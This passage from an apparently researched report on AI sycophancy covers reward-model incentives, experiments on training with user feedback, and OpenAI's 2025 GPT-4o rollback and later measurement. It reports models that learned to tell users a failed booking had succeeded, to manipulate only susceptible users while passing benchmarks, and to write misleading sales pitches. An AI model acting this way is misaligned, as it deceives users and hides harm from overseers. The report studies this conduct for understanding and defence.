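How strongly raters prefer one reply to another matters in a similar way. For example, they might prefer a flattering reply to each of nine corrections 60 per cent of the time, but prefer a tenth, exceptionally clear correction to the flattery 99 per cent of the time. Although most raters choose flattery in nine of the ten comparisons, a reward model that fits these choices gives corrections a slightly higher average score, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones.

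Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the replies that endorsed the error scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. An average over all the questions could therefore show little change even if the model became more sycophantic on about a third of them.

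The standard test of sycophancy counts how often a model changes its answer when the user makes a claim. This count is hard to interpret. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that it doesn't separate how far the claim moves the model from how firmly the model held its original answer. Training after the initial stage on raw text changes that firmness far more than it changes the claim's effect.

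The evidence on model size is also inconsistent. Shapira and colleagues cite studies in which larger models were more sycophantic, whereas *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a comparison of 17 models in which larger models and those trained in reasoning were more resistant to sycophancy. The experiments below mostly use small models, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

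### When users supply the reward

A user's thumbs-up is more closely tied to revenue than a paid rater's judgement, because satisfied users come back, but it may be a worse guide to the truth. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people who rate answers to their own questions favour agreement more than outside raters do, because they are more likely to share any mistaken belief behind the question.

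*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when some users reward harmful replies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and signalled whether they liked each reply. The researchers trained the model towards replies the users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the cycle with new ratings.

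In one set of conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, liked being encouraged, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when someone asked whether to try smoking, and to agree with even the most extreme political views. The model learned these behaviors in only a few rounds of training.

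These results are not very surprising, since the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward such replies. In a more worrying test, they made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible, with background descriptions implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat the other 98 per cent properly. This still happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

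Even a small group of susceptible users can affect what a model learns. Suppose these users reward only encouragement and everyone else rewards only good advice. If 2 users in 100 are susceptible, a model that gives everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-ups. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets 100. The gain is small, but nothing in this reward offsets it.

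A company might not notice the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through published tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often hardly changed. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. To find the problem, a tester would have had to examine conversations like the ones used in training, which outsiders seldom have.

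No real users took part in the experiment. The nearest comparison is Meta's later trial of hearts as a reward, where the researchers reported nothing as alarming as encouragement to take drugs. That is reassuring about the typical user but less so about small groups, because an average over a large population can hide what happens to 2 per cent of it.

### Longer conversations and returning users

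Chai, an app on which people talk to characters and artificial friends, rewarded replies according to what users did next. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe two signals that a reply was good: the user kept sending messages afterwards, or the user did not press the button for a new reply. A reward model learned to predict one signal or both. The app then generated several replies to each message, normally four, and showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. The underlying chatbot, which the company had trained further on novels, stayed the same.

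The two signals had quite different effects in a 30-day A/B test with new users. The figures are changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicted that | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| the conversation would continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| the user would not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| both would happen | +16.8% | +30.3% |

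The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the first reward probably led to lower retention than the other two. The difference between those two could be due to chance. The reward that lengthened conversations the most brought back the fewest people, which supports the XiaoIce team's view that a company should look beyond the current chat.

Rewarding explicit approval increased engagement even less. Of the replies that Chai's users rated, 84 per cent received the maximum of four stars. A reward model that aimed for four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. One that aimed only to avoid the lowest rating lengthened them by 8.7 per cent. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than producing top-rated ones. Factors other than content also affected engagement, since an extra second of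 waiting shortened conversations by about 3 per cent.

These results come from large numbers of real customers, but the paper is the company's own account, and in several places it has an X where a number should be. It doesn't analyse whether the winning replies were kinder, funnier or more flattering than the rejected ones, or whether the people who came back were better off. It shows that a company can increase retention by selecting replies for it, but leaves open whether the method selects for sycophancy.

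### Sales, votes and clicks

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote competing versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. These choices stood in for real sales as the reward. One training method kept only the winning version. A second, called text feedback, also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.

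GPT-4o then checked whether the messages contradicted or went beyond the facts supplied. The table gives the results for text feedback. Gains are measured from an even 50 per cent, so a gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won about 56 per cent of its contests against the original.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
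| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both training methods, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less often false.

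The title refers to a bargain in which competitors succeed by behaving badly, but how much they gained from bad behaviour varied widely. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57 per cent, from about 9 to 14 in every thousand, while its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a point. The abstract makes the pattern look neater than it was, because it pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales from one training method with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing from the other. Its election figures also combine results from two different models.

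Some of the commercial gain carries over to people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions by Llama and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. But they never received the products, so they could not return or review them. A shop that rewarded its AI sales assistant for completed purchases minus refunds might get a more honest assistant.

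### Warmth without a reward for approval

A company can also make a chatbot friendlier by training it on friendly replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this makes a chatbot's answers worse. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model factual and medical questions.

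The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions. The gap grew to 11 points when users suggested a wrong answer and to 11.9 when they said they were sad. It shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed deference or admiration towards the chatbot. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026), most models call it a hoax when asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

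Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. They trained three of the models in the same way on direct, unemotional "cold" replies, and these models stayed about as accurate as before or improved. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 6.99 points. All but the smallest warm model did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would miss the loss of accuracy.

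The rewriting may have made some training examples less accurate without the team noticing, since they compared only a sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals. The cold replies don't fully rule this out, because cutting a reply down to its facts may be easier than adding sympathy without blurring them. When the researchers instructed three of the models to be warm instead of training them further, the effect was smaller and less consistent. The published paper's title includes the word "can", which fits the evidence better than the more sweeping title of the team's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

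This experiment used no user ratings or sales, yet the models became more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften hard truths when they want to be kind, and that models learn to do the same from human writing. If so, a company that wants only a pleasant tone may also get some unwanted agreement.

### An objective of approval is not an intention to deceive

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word "sycophancy" traditionally implies a human motive, calculated insincerity for personal gain. The training experiments don't establish that a language model has this motive, and a reward can produce pleasing falsehoods without it. Similarly, a bee orchid attracts bees by looking like a bee, without any plan to fool them. Its ancestors reproduced more successfully the more they looked like bees.

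The booking experiment comes closest to deception. The model had the error message in its input but told the user that the booking had succeeded. Most people would call this a lie if a travel agent did it, but training could have produced the false statement just because users rated it well.

Williams and colleagues also had a model from the therapy experiment write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified encouraging harmful behaviour as good for the user, and quite often the text expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own benefit. The researchers were cautious about treating this as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer. They think training had distorted the reasoning so that it justified whatever the reward favoured.

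Engineers should care about the difference, even if the traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket may not, because a model can mislead people without any sign of a plan in its written reasoning. To find the cause, they also have to look at which behaviour was rewarded.

### How well the fixes hold

One simple fix is to prompt the reward model to favour truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then picked less sycophantic replies, but the improvement was modest. For comparison, they used a perfect judge that always prefers the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, each judge chose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to flatter. The ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time, and the perfect judge about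 25 per cent. Better judging could therefore help a great deal, but the researchers had no real judge that good.

Williams and colleagues tried adding standard safety examples to the training data, which made up as much as 75 per cent of it in some runs. This improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to avoid bad ratings more subtly, by steering users away from booking.

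Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points for agreement with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

λ = (1/β) ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

Here *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(β*r*) over agreeing replies, and *m*₀ is the same average over corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the first example, where agreement always earns one extra point, the penalty is exactly one point. In the example with the brilliant flattery, it is 0.85 points at β = 1. Either way, agreement returns to its original 20 per cent, so the penalty does not remove the sycophancy the model had before this stage of training.

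Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the scores a reward model used to choose among several replies. Recognising agreement reliably is the harder problem, because a reply can support a false belief through what it leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector may also teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Somebody also has to know that the belief is false, which is much harder for a plan to sell dog coats than for a question about capital cities.

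*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because raters must reduce everything they value to a choice between two replies and can easily mistake agreement for quality. Collecting more of the same comparisons would reproduce that bias, but the argument is too strong if it means that preference data can never help. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the direction of training depends on which replies people compare and how decisively they choose, so clearer corrections or better-informed raters could reverse that direction. *Via Negativa* proposes training on what a model must not do instead of what people like, but someone would still have to identify bad agreement.

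A single remedy may also miss some kinds of sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) examined a model's internal activity in 948 situations that put it under social pressure. They found three patterns that relied on different internal mechanisms, though the replies looked much alike. A program given only the text identified the pattern correctly 57.8 per cent of the time. A penalty that suppresses one pattern might therefore leave another in place, and reading the replies might not show which one remained.

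For warm models, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. They have not tested either idea. Any of these fixes would also have to pass the A/B test before release. If users give the corrected model fewer thumbs-ups, it will look worse than the old one in the company's data.

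## Company records: GPT-4o, public leaderboards and the drive for daily users

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT that users had liked in an A/B test, although some of the company's own testers distrusted it. OpenAI withdrew the version within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people absurdly. This is the best-documented case of a company putting users' approval ahead of other evidence, though the accounts come from people with different interests.

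OpenAI gave its own account in its post-mortem of 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), written for the *New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. A *Wall Street Journal* article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), also draws on unnamed people. OpenAI has reason to present the failure as an honest mistake, and employees have reason to remember having warned against it.

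### Training on customers' choices

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies to the same message and lets them choose the one they prefer. People involved in the training told the *Journal* that OpenAI used these choices to train the model, a method known internally as LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". It resembles training on paid raters' comparisons, except that customers do the rating, millions of times a day.

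The woman with the dog coats could help train ChatGPT without knowing it. If it shows her two replies, one calling her shop inspired and the other asking about the rent, her choice influences how it responds to the next person with a business plan.

Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on such signals did hardly any better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people who worked on the model. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote on chatbots' replies, it did far better than the company expected. Flattery may not be the only reason. Someone who wants help with an email may reasonably prefer a quick, friendly draft, and a science test would not measure those qualities.

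Using the same signals apparently brought people back. One person who worked on the model described the rise in daily users as "a 'wow' bump", without giving a number. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

### The candidate called HH

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI began tracking in early 2023 how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. He recalled that this was controversial because researchers had cared whether a demonstration was impressive and saw little point in counting visits. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, defended this measure as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

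For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tested them on some users. Employees called the version that did best HH. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves.

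| Stage | OpenAI's public account | What unnamed employees told the *Times* |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing | Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit finding | Model Behavior thought HH felt off, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |

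The accounts of the hands-on testing are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal test. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Either way, the company knew some of its experts had doubts. It says it released the model because of positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call".

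HH's success in the A/B test does not by itself show that flattery brought users back. The engineers had also worked on science, coding and memory, and any of these could have done so. To isolate the effect of flattery, OpenAI would have needed to compare two versions that differed in little else.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

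The public mocked a model that testers had preferred, possibly because a person in an A/B test sees only the praise for her own idea, which might be deserved. Once people posted their conversations online, everyone could see the model giving the same praise to bad ideas, including one about soggy cereal. The loudest critics may also have had different tastes from the average tester.

### How the reward shifted

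OpenAI first explained publicly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o update sycophantic*, a copy of a report from The Verge. In its more specific post-mortem, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

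As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the existing training scores a frank reply 3 points above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance 1.2 points towards flattery.

| Changes included | Frank reply's lead | Training favours |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | frank |
| any one | 1.8 | frank |
| any two | 0.6 | frank |
| all three | −0.6 | flattering |

A team that tests the changes one at a time will see the frank reply win every time. It will see the switch to flattery only if it tests the combined model for it. OpenAI tested the combined model, but its release process included no specific test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

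Their account of the internal investigation agrees with OpenAI's on the main cause. The teams that examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The post-mortem does not identify the primary reward signal or give any weights, so outsiders can't tell how large the shift was.

It also leaves out the longer history. The thumbs ratings were a new reward in April, but if the *Journal*'s sources are right, side-by-side choices had been shaping GPT-4o since before its release. In that case the update strengthened an existing pressure, and removing the April changes would reduce the model's sycophancy but not eliminate it.

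OpenAI still considers user ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This fits Chai's finding that avoiding the lowest rating lengthened conversations more than aiming for the highest. But relying on thumbs-down alone would not remove the problem, as the failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment showed.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. This would give a team working on tone more power, provided that managers act on concerns that nobody can yet quantify.

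### The version it went back to

OpenAI restored a version from late March, which employees called GG, and described it as having more balanced responses. But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. They say OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

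In March, before HH, Altman and other executives received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said these messages drew the company's attention to a new kind of behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, or how much worse one version was than another, but they do show that the concern extended beyond one bad weekend in April.

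User complaints forced the withdrawal of HH in three days. GG became the default again without a comparable protest, and GPT-4o models remained the default until August. Public complaint therefore seems to work best against flattery obvious enough to be funny. Milder flattery can survive because each user has to notice it alone, and the person most affected may be the least likely to complain.

### What LM Arena's votes are worth

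LM Arena lets anyone put the same question to two chatbots and choose the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each chatbot. On the scale the site uses, which comes from chess, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A model's expected score is 50 per cent against a rival with an equal rating, 64 per cent with a 100-point lead and 76 per cent with a 200-point lead. If two models are equally useful but a more flattering tone wins one of them an extra 6 contests in every 100, its expected score rises from 50 to 56 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 42 points. If several rivals have ratings within that range, the more flattering model passes them all without giving better advice.

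LM Arena's votes measure approval, since voters don't buy anything and LM Arena never learns whether they acted on an answer or regretted it. The votes have some advantages over a company's own tests, because voters choose their own questions and don't know which company made which answer. Someone who asks for code can also run it before voting, but flattery can influence the vote most when the voter can't check the answer.

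When Meta released the Llama 4 family in April 2025, it promoted the version called Maverick with a high LM Arena score. That score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the Maverick that developers could download. LM Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and later ranked the downloadable version far lower.

OpenAI also watched the site closely, according to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources. GPT-4o had reached the top in 2024 with record scores. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 moved well ahead of OpenAI's models, and within weeks Altman told his staff to get back to the top.

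### The complaint that GPT-5 was cold

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, explains that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal to train GPT-5 directly against it. This is a commercial use of a method similar to the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed.

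Many users disliked the result. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the largest user backlash in the company's history. Some people missed GPT-4o's warmth, but the protest was not only about flattery. OpenAI had also removed the older models without warning, which gave people whose work depended on a familiar model reason to be annoyed. Altman said that OpenAI had "screwed some things up" in the rollout, and that only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* adds that people without delusions can form powerful bonds with a chatbot.

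Developers reacted differently. Altman told reporters that revenue from OpenAI's API, the service through which developers build the models into their own software, roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch. Platformer wrote that GPT-5 was clearly better at coding. Programmers can usually test the code a model writes, and may not care whether it sounds friendly.

Within days OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the warmer, more agreeable model. It presented the return as a response to feedback, but only paying subscribers could use the model. Later in August the company made GPT-5 warmer too, adding phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI had not explained how such praise differs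 from sycophancy.

The objection is reasonable, but a phrase alone doesn't show whether a chatbot is sycophantic. "Good question" is harmless before an honest answer, but misleading if the chatbot says it to everybody as a compliment. OpenAI said that the added warmth had not increased sycophancy. This is plausible for a small change, but the company was comparing the update with the previous GPT-5 personality, and it gave no scores in its statement.

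Altman, quoted in Search Engine Journal, said the real solution was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more. By the autumn, users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This lets someone who wants frank criticism ask for it. It may do less for someone who chooses "friendly" for its kind wording and doesn't expect the advice to change too.

### From Code Orange to code red

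According to the *Journal*, OpenAI declared a "code orange" in the spring of 2025 to deal with sycophancy. It declared another in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the October announcement. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

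A 5 per cent goal gives engineers a reason to prefer whichever version of the chatbot brings people back, and Meta's tests of its artificial characters show that updates to a chatbot can have effects of about that size. Engineers could reach the goal without making the chatbot flatter anyone, through faster replies, better search or a popular image generator.

Turley's explanation may also have been incomplete. A few weeks after GPT-5 came out, Google's new image generator briefly helped its Gemini app replace ChatGPT at the top of the app store, so growth could have slowed because of a better rival as easily as because of a colder tone.

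On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he told staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. The *Journal* adds that he wanted to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks. In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena". He also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on facts about the user and earlier conversations.

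Signals like these had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The *Journal* reports that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the approach. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming overly agreeable. The company also says it changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

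OpenAI could be right about this. A training signal that causes harm when it dominates may be useful when something else limits it. GPT-5's training included a score for sycophancy, while GPT-4o's primary reward apparently had no such score alongside it. The balance still depends on how well the score detects subtle agreement.

### What 0.1 per cent means

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Business and education customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages.

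The figure suggests that very few people wanted the old model, but it understates demand among those who had a choice. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman had kept GPT-4o available only to paying users, while OpenAI's percentage appears to count all users. If one daily user in ten paid, the share among people who could select GPT-4o would be 1 per cent. Those people also had to choose it over a newer default.

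Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1 per cent of 100 million daily users could mean about 100,000 people a day. Some were so attached to GPT-4o that they built their own imitations through the API, where the model was still available. A company can lose 100,000 customers with little effect on its revenue, but they may include many of the people who care most about the product.

Many people may have moved to newer models because these provided enough of the same warmth, so the low figure also doesn't prove that users stopped wanting what GPT-4o had offered. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's fans directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It would take measurement to know whether OpenAI also reproduced some of GPT-4o's easy agreement.

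### What the companies measure now

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large reductions in sycophancy, using different tests. OpenAI's results come from the GPT-5 system card. Anthropic's comparison of its Claude models comes secondhand from *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), an online check of company claims. Anthropic's figures on real conversations come from its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

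| Company and method | Models or conversations | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed test messages | GPT-4o to GPT-5's fast model | sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052 |
| OpenAI, fixed test messages | GPT-4o to GPT-5's reasoning model | score fell from 0.145 to 0.040 |
| OpenAI, early A/B tests | GPT-4o to GPT-5's fast model | 69% less sycophancy for free users, 75% less for paying users |
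| Anthropic, Petri test set | Claude Opus 4.1 to the Claude 4.5 models | scores 70–85% lower |
| Anthropic, real conversations | requests for personal guidance | sycophancy in 38% of conversations on spirituality and 25% on relationships |

OpenAI's results from live traffic are more persuasive than its other results because they cover what customers actually asked. They are still preliminary, and a relative reduction does not show how common the problem was. A fall of 69 per cent could mean a drop from 10 replies in 100 to about 3, or from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 1,000. The comparison also uses GPT-4o as its baseline, which OpenAI already knew was too agreeable.

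OpenAI also used a sycophancy score in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. The system card does not make clear whether the same grader produced the published results. A different grader, or people checking the advice against known facts, would give a better test.

Anthropic's figures on real conversations show why a low average rate of flattery can be misleading. A chatbot may rarely flatter people about spreadsheets but often do so when they ask about a partner or a spiritual experience. In those conversations, the chatbot has only the user's side, and there may be nobody else present to disagree.

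OpenAI has published more about dependence and mental health for its newer models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI introduced tests for mental health and emotional reliance at the same time. These overlap with tests for sycophancy, since a model that endorses a delusion fails both, but a model could pass the new tests and still praise a hopeless business plan.

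In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, then the model for paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI says in the Japanese text of its announcement that the model now offers useful corrections where simply agreeing would not help. The contents list of the accompanying system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), includes no separate test of sycophancy, but the card does report simulated conversations with difficult users. Compared with the June version of the previous model, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 1.1 to 3.9 per cent in conversations about emotional reliance and from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent in those about self-harm. OpenAI treats only the second increase as statistically significant.

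The company released the update anyway because its trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and it promised to investigate why the results disagreed. Unlike in April 2025, the live trials looked for bad responses rather than only counting how many people liked the model. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary conversations. But as in April 2025, OpenAI released the product after getting one reassuring set of results and one worrying set.

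OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) sets out the rule that a model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It reports that Astra handled emotional reliance better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with under-18 protections switched on.

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026 on two outside studies that also found progress. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. These findings support OpenAI's claim that it has reduced the most dangerous agreement. They provide less evidence about everyday flattery, which seldom leads to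 an emergency but reaches many more people.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Transluce and three other organisations will assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from the inside. If their work extends to A/B tests, they could answer questions that can't be answered by testing the finished chatbot.

### One company and its competitors

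The public knows an unusual amount about OpenAI because HH failed publicly and many employees then talked to reporters. This doesn't show that OpenAI is more careless than companies whose internal messages have stayed private, or that every company made the same decisions.

Some of the pressure extends beyond OpenAI. All the major developers can gain from a high place on LM Arena, and a rival's success there can change another company's priorities, as Gemini 3's did. Employees also take methods with them when they change companies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI hired rapidly as it grew, and that many recruits came from technology companies that try to keep users on a screen. Meta's papers describe the same practice of training on engagement signals and then choosing between versions in A/B tests.

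Companies still respond to that pressure differently. Nie and colleagues at Meta recognised that thumbs-up ratings favoured flattery and did not use them directly in reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI added them to its training in April 2025. The *Journal* reported that Anthropic had moved slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients by late 2025. A business that pays for a chatbot to review contracts may care more about missed errors than about daily visits, so a company with many such customers has less to gain from making its chatbot charming.

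OpenAI's customers also want different things. The people who mocked HH and the people who mourned GPT-4o may have been largely different groups, and a count of daily users doesn't distinguish between them. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to a billion by August 2026, after OpenAI made its default model less sycophantic and while it was retiring GPT-4o. So a company can reduce flattery and keep growing. The growth doesn't show that honesty attracted anyone, because the models also became more capable and the free service improved.

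OpenAI probably holds better evidence. Its early A/B tests of GPT-5 measured how much less sycophantic the model was with free and paying users. Its usual tests also track patterns of use, so it could check whether the same people came back less often. The system card's section on sycophancy reports only how the model behaved. Return rates would not isolate the effect of flattery, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, but they would show whether OpenAI had to give up daily users to release a franker chatbot.

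## Companion apps: what audits and sudden product changes reveal

Most people open ChatGPT to get something done and grow fond of it later, if at all. Customers of companion apps want someone who seems glad to hear from them, so affection is part of what these apps sell.

This makes it hard to say when a companion flatters too much, because someone who pays for an adoring boyfriend and gets one has what she wanted. Her interests are easier to identify when she has decided to stop talking and the app tries to keep her, or when the company changes the boyfriend after she has become attached to him. Researchers have studied both situations.

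### What the customer pays for

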